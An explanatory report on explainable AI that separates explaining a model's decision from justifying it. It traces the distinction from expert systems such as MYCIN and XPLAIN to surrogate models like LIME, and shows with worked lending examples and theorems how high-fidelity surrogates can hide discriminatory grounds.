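# Explanation and justification in explainable AI, and why surrogate models can supply one in place of the other

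## What separates an explanation from a justification

Explainable AI (XAI) is research that tries to make the decisions of computer systems understandable to the people who use, check or are affected by them. It began with the medical advice programs of the 1970s and revived in the 2010s, as organisations adopted machine-learning models that, according to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019), can hold millions of interdependent values. Such a model is a black box, meaning that its workings are hidden from the person who must judge it, or too complex for that person to understand. An explanation of a black box's decision reports what the decision actually rested on, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable. The same account can do both, but it can also do one while appearing to do the other.

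A bank might score loan applications with a small program. Every applicant starts at 100 points. The program subtracts 30 if the applicant lives in a listed postcode and 10 for each payment missed in the past year, and it approves the loan at 60 points or more. An applicant from a listed postcode with two missed payments scores 50, so the bank refuses her. She also owes other lenders more than half her yearly income, but the program doesn't use debts to calculate the score. She asks why she did not get the loan.

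The bank could answer that it refused her because of her postcode. That is true, since she would score 80 and get the money if she lived at an unlisted address. Her postcode is a ground of the refusal, meaning a factor the output depends on, so that changing it can change the output. Naming it gives her an explanation, though few people would accept an address as a good reason to refuse credit.

Or the bank could point to her debts. A careful lender may well turn down someone who owes that much, so this is quite a strong justification. But it doesn't explain the decision, because she would still have scored 50 with no debts. Citing her missed payments would both explain and justify the decision, since she would have scored 70 with a clean record and a lender has fair reason to worry about missed payments. The explanation would still be incomplete, because the bank would not have rejected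 an applicant from another postcode for two missed payments. If it gave them as the only reason, it would be misreporting its grounds.

Someone can give the debt answer honestly. A loan officer might have the applicant's file but never have seen the scoring program. When her manager asks whether the refusal was reasonable, she reads the file, finds the debts and replies that it was. She is sincere and her argument is sound. But if somebody passes her reply on to the applicant as the reason the program refused, it becomes a rationalization, a justification that someone presents as an explanation although it misreports the grounds for the decision. It is a rationalization even if the officer herself believes that the program counted debts, because the account still doesn't match the program's grounds.

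### Reasons for acting

Philosophers of action distinguished explaining what a person does from justifying it long before anyone needed the distinction for software. A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration in light of which a person acted. An explanatory reason is whatever explains why she acted, including things she never considered. Suppose a manager turns down a job candidate who lacks a licence that the work requires. The missing licence is a normative reason for turning him down, but the manager never checked for it. Her motivating reason was that she thought him rude. He was not rude, and she heard him that way because she dislikes his accent. Her dislike belongs in any full explanation, although she would never cite it. Donald Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) is the classic statement that someone can have a reason for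 an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. Davidson argued that she acts for a reason only if it causes her action.

An action can also be right when the reason it was taken does not support it. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, describe someone who donates to Doctors Without Borders because most doctors have brown eyes. The donation is right, and people are dying for want of a doctor, which is a good reason to donate, but the donor did not act for that reason. The bank's refusal may likewise have been correct, given the debts, but reached partly on a ground that does not support it. Knoks and Slavkovik also discuss programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. The only justification available for such a program's action is that it maximised the reward, which is true but does not show whether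 the action was acceptable.

The idea of a motivating reason hardly applies to a scoring program, because the program does not take anything to be a reason. That leaves grounds and normative reasons, and someone who asks "why" could mean either. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) cites a related ambiguity that the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out, between "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics, while ball bearings are spherical because somebody wanted them to be. Even an answer to "what for?" is not enough to justify something, because the designer's purpose may be a bad one.

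### What the expert systems could not say

Researchers encountered the problem in practice with expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules collected from specialists. The best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on treating infections. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* recounts that MYCIN's explanations grew out of a debugging command Edward Shortliffe had added, which displayed, in LISP code, the rule the program was applying. His research group reasoned that showing a doctor the same rule in English would give a "partial justification" of the program's question.

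*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how MYCIN explained its questions and conclusions. When MYCIN prompted for a fact, the doctor could type WHY. In the paper's sample session, one prompt is about whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN prints that the organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, and that if the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY shows the next goal in the chain, which is to identify the organism. The command HOW shows the rule behind an earlier conclusion, or a reminder that the doctor supplied the fact. MYCIN produced these explanations from a record of the goals it had pursued and the rules it had tried, so they gave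 its real grounds, and in that respect they were better than many later explanations.

MYCIN's explanations did not show why its rules were sensible. One rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The medical reason, as Clancey (1983) sets out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason and could apply the rule correctly without it. When Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, he could not justify the rules to them using anything in the program. Some things a student might ask about had no justification, such as the order in which MYCIN tried the rules relevant to a goal, which was the order in which people had typed them in.

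Clancey reports the same gap in human experts. Physicians very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, and their attempts to do so were slow and tentative. He took this as a sign that they were not reciting steps they had consciously gone through. A justification collected from an expert may therefore not record how the expert decides. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer regarded such justifications as objective proof that a rule is correct. He called them design rationales composed after the fact, useful for later understanding why someone wrote a rule and for improving it.

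William Swartout made the missing justifications his main subject. He had already drawn the distinction in a conference paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, and he developed it in full in *XPLAIN* (1983). His test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous at slightly too high a dose. In 1979 Swartout recorded the questions medical students and fellows asked aloud while trying the program. Some wanted to know how it calculated a figure, while others wanted a justification. One asked why the dose should drop temporarily, and Swartout himself had to answer that the patient was about to have surgery, which can raise sensitivity to the drug.

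The program explained itself by translating its code. When asked about calcium, it printed that it set a reduction factor to 0.75 if the level in the blood was above 10. The reason is that high calcium, like digitalis, makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, and several pacemakers working at once can set off a fatal rhythm. The programmer needed this reason to write the code, but the program could run without it. Swartout compares the program to a cook who bakes a good cake by following a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

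His remedy was to have the computer write the advice program and record how it did so. XPLAIN had one store of causal facts, such as that low potassium makes those extra pacemakers more likely, and another of general methods, such as lowering a drug's dose when a finding that adds to its dangerous effect is present. An automatic programmer started from the goal "administer digitalis" and broke each goal into more specific ones, filling in the methods with matching facts, until it reached steps the machine could execute. When a doctor later asked why the program needed a potassium reading, XPLAIN used the record to print the causal reason: low potassium adds to the dangerous effect of digitalis on the heart, so the program lowers the dose.

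While the program runs, the dose depends on the potassium reading, and the program does not use the causal account about pacemakers. But that account shaped the code, because the automatic programmer would not have produced the potassium check if the causal link had been missing from the store of facts. XPLAIN's justifications therefore correctly reported why the program had the form it had, although they did not add to the grounds for any single dose. Swartout contrasted this with canned text, which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to parts of the code. People can change the code without changing the text, so a canned justification may be medically sound but no longer describe what the program does.

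(Swartout counted justifications as one kind of explanation. Later writers mostly keep the two words apart, and the older usage can confuse a reader who moves between the literatures.)

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, argued that traces of a program's steps suited the engineers who maintained it far better than the people who used it, and that a good explanation may have to reorganise the actual reasoning substantially and add information. They therefore had a separate problem-solving process construct the explanation. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguished the line of reasoning that the expert system followed from the line of explanation that the second process builds, which consists of plausible connections between elements of the line of reasoning. He defended this approach by arguing that human experts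 routinely do the same, since they remember little of how they solved a problem and rebuild the rest from textbook knowledge. He thought this freedom might be part of why human explanations are so good. He even suggested that when a system's strategy is too complicated for a user, the explainer could substitute a more understandable one.

*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) describes a tool that rebuilt possible lines of reasoning that might justify whichever part of a manufacturing plan the user had questioned, without relying on the trace. The resulting accounts are easier to read, and they may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a plan is any good. But the method does not guarantee that the system followed the reasoning presented. Such an account is a justification by design, and it becomes a rationalization when a user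 takes it for a report of how the system reached its answer.

### The distinction in machine learning

Most of Swartout's approach doesn't work for machine learning, because a learned model gets its internal values from an automatic fit to data, and no author chose each value for a reason that a program could have recorded. The terms remained in use, however. A survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, supplied two definitions that Miller adopted in his review. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. A justification conveys why a decision is good, but is not necessarily meant to describe how the decision was actually made. This definition allows for cases like the missed payments, where the good reason is also a real ground for the decision.

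Justifications of this kind can be useful. In *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, Biran and McKeown (2017) used domain knowledge to generate them in ordinary language for people with no training in machine learning. In their experiment, the justifications significantly helped people tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. But people can learn which predictions to rely on without learning what those predictions are based on, which is what someone who suspects discrimination needs to know.

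Miller drew on what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other, and two of his points make the distinction harder to apply. He found that people rarely want all the causes of an event. They want one or two that show why it happened instead of some alternative, such as why the bank refused an application rather than approving it. An explanation can therefore leave out some grounds without being false. This also lets an explainer give the presentable ground and omit the other, as the bank does if it mentions only the missed payments.

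Miller writes that if the goal of an explanation is to make people trust a system, persuading them that the decision was correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause. He allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. He also sees a drawback, since the explainer then wants trust while the listener wants understanding. In this report's terms, he has described the conditions under which a well-meaning designer would produce rationalizations.

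A true explanation does not guarantee a justification either. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can be explainable without its use being justified, and that people can be justified in using a tool nobody can explain. A program that openly subtracts points for a postcode is explainable, but its use is unjustified. Doctors, for example, had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain decades before anyone knew how it worked. Mattioli and colleagues also cite the condition that, for an explanation to support warranted trust, the user has to understand the model's true reasoning and find that kind of reasoning agreeable. An explanation can provide the understanding, but a justification is needed to show that the reasoning deserves her agreement.

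### Surrogate models

The most common technique in XAI today, the surrogate model, resembles Wick's substitute strategy. A surrogate is a simple, readable model that imitates the outputs of a black box. To make one, a developer runs the black box on many cases and trains the simple model to predict its outputs rather than real-world outcomes. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, or a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Mittelstadt and colleagues distinguish global surrogates, which approximate the black box's decisions over all possible inputs, from local surrogates, which do so only for a few cases, typically one case and its close neighbours. Simplicity, breadth and accuracy trade off against each other, so a very simple surrogate usually covers fewer inputs or makes more errors.

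The best-known local method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the black box's outputs, not access to its inner workings. The example below applies LIME to the refused applicant, using three yes-or-no features: listed postcode, missed payments and heavy debts.

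1. Vary the input. Switch the applicant's features off in different combinations. Three features give eight versions of her, counting the original. With more features LIME draws a random sample.
2. Query the black box. Submit each version to the bank's program and record b(z) = 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The program refuses only the two versions that keep both the postcode and the missed payments.
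3. Weight by closeness. Versions that resemble the real applicant count for more. LIME's weight is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the applicant x and the version z, and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. Suppose σ is such that each switched feature halves the weight, giving 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛.
4. Fit a linear model. Choose the linear model g that makes the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z) · (b(z) − g(z))², as small as possible, with a penalty for using many features so that the result stays readable.

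For these eight versions, leaving the penalty aside, the fit comes out at

g = −0.44 + 0.67 × postcode + 0.67 × missed payments + 0 × debts.

This result is decent because it gives equal weight to the two real grounds for the refusal and none to the debts, which did not affect the decision. But the applicant could not learn from it that the program refuses her only when both features are present, because a linear model cannot represent that condition. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with someone who will believe that a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings, and ask whether the belief depends wholly on the legs, wholly on the wings, or weakly on each. They also point out that a feature's influence can vary with the size of the change. Here, one fewer missed payment would have been enough for the applicant to get the loan, and removing the other missed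 payment as well would have made no further difference.

The figure of 0.67 also depends partly on the analyst's choices. If the analyst counts all eight versions equally, however distant, both weights fall to 0.5, although the bank's program hasn't changed. The analyst also decides which features the surrogate may use, and a surrogate built without postcode cannot give it a weight.

### Measuring agreement and fairness

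Developers usually judge a surrogate by its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the black box. For a surrogate s, a black box b and a set X of n test cases,

fidelity(s) = (number of cases x in X with s(x) = b(x)) / n.

A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 950 of 1,000 applications has a fidelity of 0.95 on those applications, but a surrogate that does well on last year's applicants may do badly on this year's. In the expert-system literature, an explanation had fidelity if it accurately reflected the system's knowledge and reasoning. Something close to that is now usually called faithfulness, the extent to which an account reports the grounds the model used. Checking faithfulness requires establishing those grounds independently, for instance by changing one input at a time and watching the output. Measuring fidelity involves no such check, and high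 fidelity does not guarantee faithfulness, because two models can agree on every case tested while relying on different grounds. Some researchers regard an unfaithful surrogate as a rationalization, while others regard it as an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that helps people understand the thing modelled.

It matters greatly which grounds an explanation leaves out. A sensitive feature is an attribute, such as race or sex, that decisions should not or legally may not be based on. A proxy is a permitted feature that is correlated with a sensitive one and can stand in for it. In a city where people of different races live in different districts, the bank's list of postcodes may sort applicants by race even though the program has no entry for race.

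One common measure of unequal outcomes is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. For groups A and B,

gap(b) = | P(b(x) = approve, given x in A) − P(b(x) = approve, given x in B) |.

If the bank approves 60 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women, the gap is 0.15. The gap measures outcomes and does not show the grounds for the decisions. A model can use sex and still show no gap if other features offset it, and a gap can arise from grounds that most people would accept. A surrogate makes its own decisions, so its gap, gap(s), may be smaller than that of the black box it imitates. A bank could publish the surrogate and its smaller gap as an account of how it lends while still using the black box. This would be fairwashing, which means giving the false impression that a model respects ethical values. Mattioli and colleagues say the risk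 arises because any explanation simple enough for a person to follow has to leave something out.

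## How a surrogate can match a model and leave out its real ground

An imaginary lender receives 1,000 loan applications, half from group A and half from group B. Its black box approves everyone in A and refuses everyone in B. The city is segregated, with 95% of A living in the north and 95% of B in the south. A developer who has the applicants' addresses but not their groups fits a surrogate to the black box's outputs and gets a single rule: refuse anyone who lives in the south.

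| Applicants | Number | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, north | 475 | approve | approve |
| Group A, south | 25 | approve | refuse |
| Group B, north | 25 | refuse | approve |
| Group B, south | 475 | refuse | refuse |

The two models agree on 950 applicants, so the surrogate has a fidelity of 0.95, although it has no input for group. But address is never a ground for the black box's decisions. Changing only an applicant's group always changes the black box's decision and never the surrogate's, while moving her across the city without changing her group changes only the surrogate's. Someone in group B who believed the surrogate might move north, apply again and be refused again.

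Fidelity is high here only because of where people live. If all 1,000 applicants swapped groups but stayed in their homes, the two models would agree on 50 of them, and fidelity would fall from 0.95 to 0.05 even though neither model had changed. In a city where half of each group lived in each district, fidelity would be 0.5.

The surrogate does much less to hide the disparity. The black box approves all of A and none of B, a demographic parity gap of 100 percentage points. The surrogate approves 475 of the 500 people in A and 25 of the 500 in B, a gap of 90 points. Anyone who compared its approvals by group would see that something was badly wrong. But they would probably blame the lender's policy on districts, and if they persuaded the lender to ignore addresses, the black box's approvals would stay the same.

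### How much disparity high fidelity can hide

The gap falls by exactly 10 points because of a general limit. The derivation here is original to this report and uses only the definitions of fidelity and the parity gap.

Let d_A be the share of group A on whom the two models disagree, and d_B the corresponding share of group B. Each disagreement moves one person from approved to refused or back, so the two models' approval rates for A can differ by at most d_A, and their rates for B by at most d_B. Their parity gaps can therefore differ by at most d_A + d_B. If the groups make up shares p_A and p_B of all the cases, the disagreements add up to

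p_A · d_A + p_B · d_B = 1 − F,

where F is the surrogate's fidelity. Write p for the smaller of the two shares. Putting p in place of both can only lower the left-hand side, so p · (d_A + d_B) ≤ 1 − F, and

|gap(b) − gap(s)| ≤ (1 − F) / p.

For the segregated city, this gives 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10, which equals the actual fall. The limit is much weaker when one group is small. The table shows the largest possible difference between the two gaps, in percentage points.

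| Smaller group's share of cases | Fidelity 0.90 | Fidelity 0.95 | Fidelity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 20% | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 10% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 2% | 100 | 100 | 50 |

A surrogate can reach the bottom right-hand figure, though that figure may look too pessimistic. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 applicants belong to a minority, group C, and that half of C and half of everyone else have missed a payment. The black box refuses everyone who has missed a payment and everyone in C. A surrogate that refuses only for missed payments differs from the black box on 10 people, the members of C with clean records, so its fidelity is 0.99. The black box approves 50% of the majority and nobody in C, while the surrogate approves 50% of both groups, so the surrogate's approval gap is zero.

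Developers could largely fix this by reporting fidelity for each group. If the surrogate's fidelity is F_A within group A and F_B within group B, the gaps differ by at most (1 − F_A) + (1 − F_B), however small either group is. In the example, fidelity within group C is only 0.5, which should alarm readers. The bound based on overall fidelity is even weaker for fairness measures that cover fewer people. If the measure compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, p becomes the share of all applicants who belong to the smaller group and would repay.

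Fidelity may be uneven in practice. In their survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) report that local surrogates tend to fit minorities less well, because there are fewer cases like theirs to fit. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network on California housing data from the middle 80% of the income distribution and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. He measured fidelity as the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduced. This was about 0.65 for both the middle of the distribution and the richest tenth, but only 0.29 for the poorest tenth. The richest tenth was also outside the training data, so being unlike the training cases doesn't always mean a worse fit.

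### Perfect fidelity and the wrong feature

At a fidelity of 1 the bound is zero, so the surrogate must reproduce the whole disparity, but it can still leave out the model's real ground for refusing applicants. Suppose the 50 applicants who live outside their group's usual district all move, so that everyone in A is in the north and everyone in B is in the south. "Refuse if south" now matches the black box on every applicant, and no one could use the lender's records to tell it apart from "refuse if in B".

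Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) prove a theorem about this possibility in *How do I fool you?*. They sort features into those users want a model to rely on, those users prohibit, and those users don't mind either way. An acceptable explanation contains the desired features and none of the prohibited ones. They assume that users will trust a black box if its explanation is acceptable and has high enough fidelity, and that users who could see inside the black box would trust it only if it used acceptable features itself. An explanation is potentially misleading if users who rely on it would judge the black box differently from users who could see inside.

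Theorem 3.1 states that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be potentially misleading. The proof needs only two features, a desired one, x₁, and a prohibited one, x₂. Let x₁ follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and let x₂ equal x₁ in every case. Then take

b(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise,

s(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Since x₁ and x₂ are always equal, b and s always give the same output, so the surrogate's fidelity is 1. But the black box uses only the prohibited feature, and the surrogate uses only the desired one.

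Two real features are rarely identical, so a critic could dismiss this as a curiosity. Theorem 3.2 deals with features that are merely correlated. Write L(f, g) for the share of cases on which models f and g disagree, so that a surrogate's fidelity is 1 − L(s, b). The theorem involves five models:

- b, a black box that users would not trust if they saw its features;
- s, the best surrogate for b, which may use any feature;
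- b₊, the best acceptable black box;
- s′, the best surrogate for b₊, which may use any feature;
- s₊, the best acceptable surrogate for b₊.

Two quantities measure the cost of being acceptable. The restriction error, ε_R = L(b₊, b), is small if the permitted features can stand in for the prohibited ones. The other,

ε_A = L(s₊, b₊) − L(s′, b₊),

is the extra error from requiring the surrogate for b₊ to be acceptable as well. That should usually be small, because b₊ does not use the prohibited features in the first place. If users tolerate surrogates with an error of up to ε₊, then s₊ is potentially misleading whenever

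L(s, b) + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊.

If a simple model can imitate the black box well, and the prohibited features can be reconstructed from other features, then a simple model can also imitate the black box well without using the prohibited ones.

(The paper prints the two terms of ε_A in the opposite order, which seems to be a slip. Since s′ is the best surrogate for b₊, the printed difference could never be above zero, yet the paper requires it to be at least zero. The proof works with the order given above.)

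The proof uses the fact that if two models disagree on a case, at least one of them must also disagree with any third model. So L(s₊, b) is at most L(s₊, b₊) + ε_R, which equals L(s′, b₊) + ε_A + ε_R. Because s′ imitates b₊ at least as well as s does, L(s′, b₊) is no larger than L(s, b₊), and that in turn is at most L(s, b) + ε_R. Adding these up gives

L(s₊, b) ≤ L(s, b) + 2ε_R + ε_A.

In the original segregated city, suppose users object only to the use of group and don't insist on any particular feature. The best unrestricted surrogate is "refuse if in B", with no error. The best model without group is "refuse if south", so ε_R is 0.05. That rule is already simple, so ε_A is zero. The theorem guarantees an acceptable surrogate with an error of at most 0.10, which is twice the actual error of 0.05.

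The conditions are not hard to meet with real data. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a bail model that used race and gender, and then built several surrogates for it. A surrogate that could include both features had a fidelity of 98.9%, and one that left them out had a fidelity of 98.2%. Calling a surrogate "potentially misleading" is only a prediction about users, which Lakkaraju and Bastani tested separately on law students.

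### How an honest developer can end up there

A developer can deliberately search for a surrogate that looks fair. But neither theorem depends on intent, and ordinary choices in fitting a surrogate can produce the same omission.

One such choice is a preference for short models. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) gives the usual goal as minimising the surrogate's error plus λ times its complexity, such as its number of rules. The method that Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. In the example with group C, the condition "or in group C" raises fidelity from 0.99 to 1. The fitting procedure leaves out this condition if the penalty for adding it is more than 0.01. This can happen even when the data contain no proxy. A ground is most likely to be lost when it decides few cases, as a rule against a small minority always does.

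The part of a model that a simple surrogate misses can also matter for accuracy. On data about medical insurance costs, Eshbaugh found that a linear surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in a neural network's predictions. The network explained 87% of the variation in the real costs, and a linear model trained directly on the data explained 78%, but the surrogate explained only 67%. The surrogate matched most of the network's behavior but missed what made the network better than a simpler model. This experiment didn't concern sensitive features, but it is a reason not to treat the last few points of fidelity as noise.

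Correlated features can make a proxy more attractive than any real ground. Imagine a black box that refuses people in group B who have low incomes. Each group has 500 applicants, of whom 300 have low incomes, so it refuses 300 people. Of those, 285 live in the south, along with 35 of the other 700 applicants. The developer wants a surrogate with a single condition:

| Rule | Cases it gets wrong | Fidelity |
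|---|---|---|
| Refuse if south | 50 | 0.95 |
| Refuse if in group B | 200 | 0.80 |
| Refuse if low income | 300 | 0.70 |

Address easily gives the best match, although the black box doesn't use it, because it reflects two real grounds. Small samples make this problem worse, even without a limit on the surrogate's length. If the developer of the original surrogate had recorded group but had only 20 applicants chosen at random, the chance that all of them lived in their group's usual district would be a little over one in three. Group and address would then fit those 20 cases equally well. According to Popoola and Sheppard, methods that give every feature a score have a related weakness, since proxies such as postcode or occupation can receive credit that a causal analysis would assign to the sensitive feature.

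Short rules can also tie in fidelity when each is partly right. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who is in B or from the south. On the original population, "refuse if south" and "refuse if in B" each get 25 people wrong, a fidelity of 0.975. The black box's parity gap is 95 points, while the surrogates' gaps are 90 and 100 respectively, so the first understates the disparity and the second overstates it. We can't choose between them on fidelity, and the software may simply pick the rule whose column comes first in the file.

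Models that perform about equally well can work in different ways. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event, and they call a set of such models a Rashomon set. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, point out that these models can differ in whether they use protected features. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) reports that when engineers use surrogates to approximate slow simulations, equally accurate surrogates can yield entirely conflicting explanations of which inputs matter. The cause may be as trivial as the random numbers used to initialize a neural network. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), changing those numbers tended to alter explanations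 more than the other sources of randomness did, even though the resulting models performed similarly.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, measured how much surrogates can differ while keeping high fidelity to the same model. They studied thieves who copy a commercial model the way a developer makes a surrogate, by training a substitute on its answers. The target models were neural networks that used US census data to predict income, employment and whether a person had moved house. They made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off a few of its internal units. On the income task, the variants mostly agreed with the target on more than 85% of cases. But with 3% or fewer of the units off, between 20% and 74% of people, depending on the settings, got a different answer from at least one variant than from the unaltered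 copy. Measures of fairness between white and Black people also varied.

Those percentages sound worse than they are, because one variant out of thousands is enough to count a person as affected. The most divergent single variant disagreed with the copy on 8% to 10% of people. The copies were also neural networks, not short rules that anyone could read. Still, the study shows that many different surrogates can have high fidelity, so a developer who reports one has made a choice, perhaps without noticing.

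The simplest reason a surrogate leaves out a feature is that the feature is missing from its data, which is why the lender's surrogate left out group. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) faced this problem with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. They used data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a county through a public records request, but they did not know which features COMPAS used. They trained one readable model to imitate the scores and another to predict who actually reoffended. If COMPAS uses a feature that helps to predict reoffending but is missing from the data, both models should tend to make errors on the same people. The two models' errors were correlated, so the researchers concluded that the data probably lacked one or more key features.

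This test is useful, but it can miss discrimination because it looks for missing features that predict the outcome. If a lender refuses people in group B although they repay as reliably as anyone else, group doesn't help to predict repayment, and there is no reason to expect the two models' errors to coincide. A missing feature can also make a model seem to use race when it doesn't. The model that imitated COMPAS assigned higher risk to African Americans than their recorded reoffending warranted. COMPAS may have used race, or it may have used something absent from the data, for which race served as a proxy in the imitating model.

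Surrogates are much less likely to omit a model's real ground when they have every relevant column. Tan and colleagues also examined a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The published data had 16 features, of which the police said the score used 8. Given all 16, the surrogate assigned importance to those 8 and none to the rest, which included race and sex. The unused features did help to predict actual shootings, so the surrogate had not excluded them simply for lacking predictive value. The researchers also tested a simpler score for weapon possession, whose formula they knew. Given 40 features, the surrogate recovered the three correct weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

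### Checking grounds as well as outputs

A surrogate that gave the same output as the black box for every possible combination of features would have to share the black box's grounds, because any change that altered one model's output would alter the other's in the same way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this complete equivalence from ordinary fidelity. In the segregated city, the surrogate matches the black box on two of the four combinations of group and address, so its fidelity is 50% if each combination is counted once. How hard it is to guarantee complete equivalence depends heavily on the kinds of model involved, and a rule short enough to read will seldom match a complex model on every combination of features.

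There is also an argument against testing combinations that never occur. Rawal and colleagues hold that an explanation of how a model treats real cases should not depend on how it treats artificial ones, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. They also hold that explanations should differ when models reach the same predictions by different mechanisms. Both demands are hard to satisfy when everyone lives in their group's usual district, because then only an artificial applicant could reveal whether the black box uses group or address. The original example is easier because it includes 50 real people who live outside their group's usual district, so comparing neighbours from different groups is enough to show which one the model uses. An auditor should therefore look first at the cases on which the surrogate fails.

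Popoola and Sheppard argue that no method can certify fair reasoning if it sees only a model's inputs and outputs. In their proof, a model discriminates against real applicants but behaves like a fair one on whatever inputs the explanation method submits, so the method gives the same account of both models. The argument is sound when the model can recognise the auditor's queries, but they draw a broader conclusion from it. An auditor who can test real applications, or make test cases that look like them, is in a stronger position than the one in the proof.

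Explaining one decision at a time has a more basic problem, which is that a person may learn nothing about the model from the explanation beyond the decision itself. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) compare the set of models that could have produced the decision with the subset that would also have produced the same explanation. They count the explanation as informative if the subset is less complex than the full set, where complexity is roughly how well the models in a set can fit random noise. They prove that explanations from several popular methods are not informative in this sense unless one already knows something about the model. It can be enough to know that a decision tree has few levels, or that an explanation holds throughout a region around the case. A bank's customer could therefore learn something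 from an explanation of her refusal if the bank publishes a short scoring program, but she may learn nothing about the model beyond the refusal if the bank won't disclose anything about how it works.

Real language models can agree on answers much more closely than on the grounds for them. Outsiders cannot examine the internals of many commercial models, so they study an open model instead, hoping it works similarly. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each deletion shifted a model's odds of answering yes. They then compared the models in pairs using r², which is 1 when a straight line perfectly predicts one model's figures from the other's. The median r² across pairs was 0.718 for the odds but 0.451 for the effects of the deletions.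 When they deleted single words instead, it was 0.719 for the odds and only 0.168 for the effects.

Part of that difference arises because competent models tend to reach the right answer, whatever they base it on. When the correct answer was yes, median agreement was 0.498 for the odds and 0.428 for the effects of deleting sentences. On the other questions, the effects agreed slightly better than the odds. Nobody had fitted these models to imitate one another, so the figures don't show how a purpose-built surrogate would perform. Chlenski and colleagues also found that a stand-in's reliability varied from question to question. They used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to guess which sentence of the passage had most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of cases where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's own answer, the guess was right 82% of the time, against 63% for a count of shared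 words. In the other two thirds, Qwen's guess was right 47% of the time.

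## The view that surrogates only rationalize

Some critics think that surrogates do not explain black boxes at all. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She was writing about decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment, where a mistake can take away someone's freedom or harm their health.

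Rudin argues that if an organisation still needs its black box, the surrogate must be wrong for some inputs. If the surrogate always gave the same output as the black box, the organisation could make its decisions with the surrogate alone. Rudin adds that a surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong one time in ten, and that people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong have no good reason to trust any of them, or the black box.

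This argument is weaker than it seems, because a bank that explains a refusal already has the black box's output and can run the surrogate on the same application to check whether the two agree. The argument also applies only to surrogates meant to cover every input. A short rule can hold without exception for one kind of applicant, such as people from a listed postcode with two missed payments, while the bank still needs the black box for everyone else.

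A more serious problem, as in the segregated city, is that the surrogate can rely on a different feature from the black box. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after release. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Since both features are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, a fairly accurate surrogate could still contain the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." She would call such surrogates summaries of predictions, or trends, rather than explanations. This would limit what an organisation could claim. A lender could say "We usually refuse people from the south", which may be a true summary of its decisions, but the summary would not support "we refused you because you live in the south", which is a claim about its grounds.

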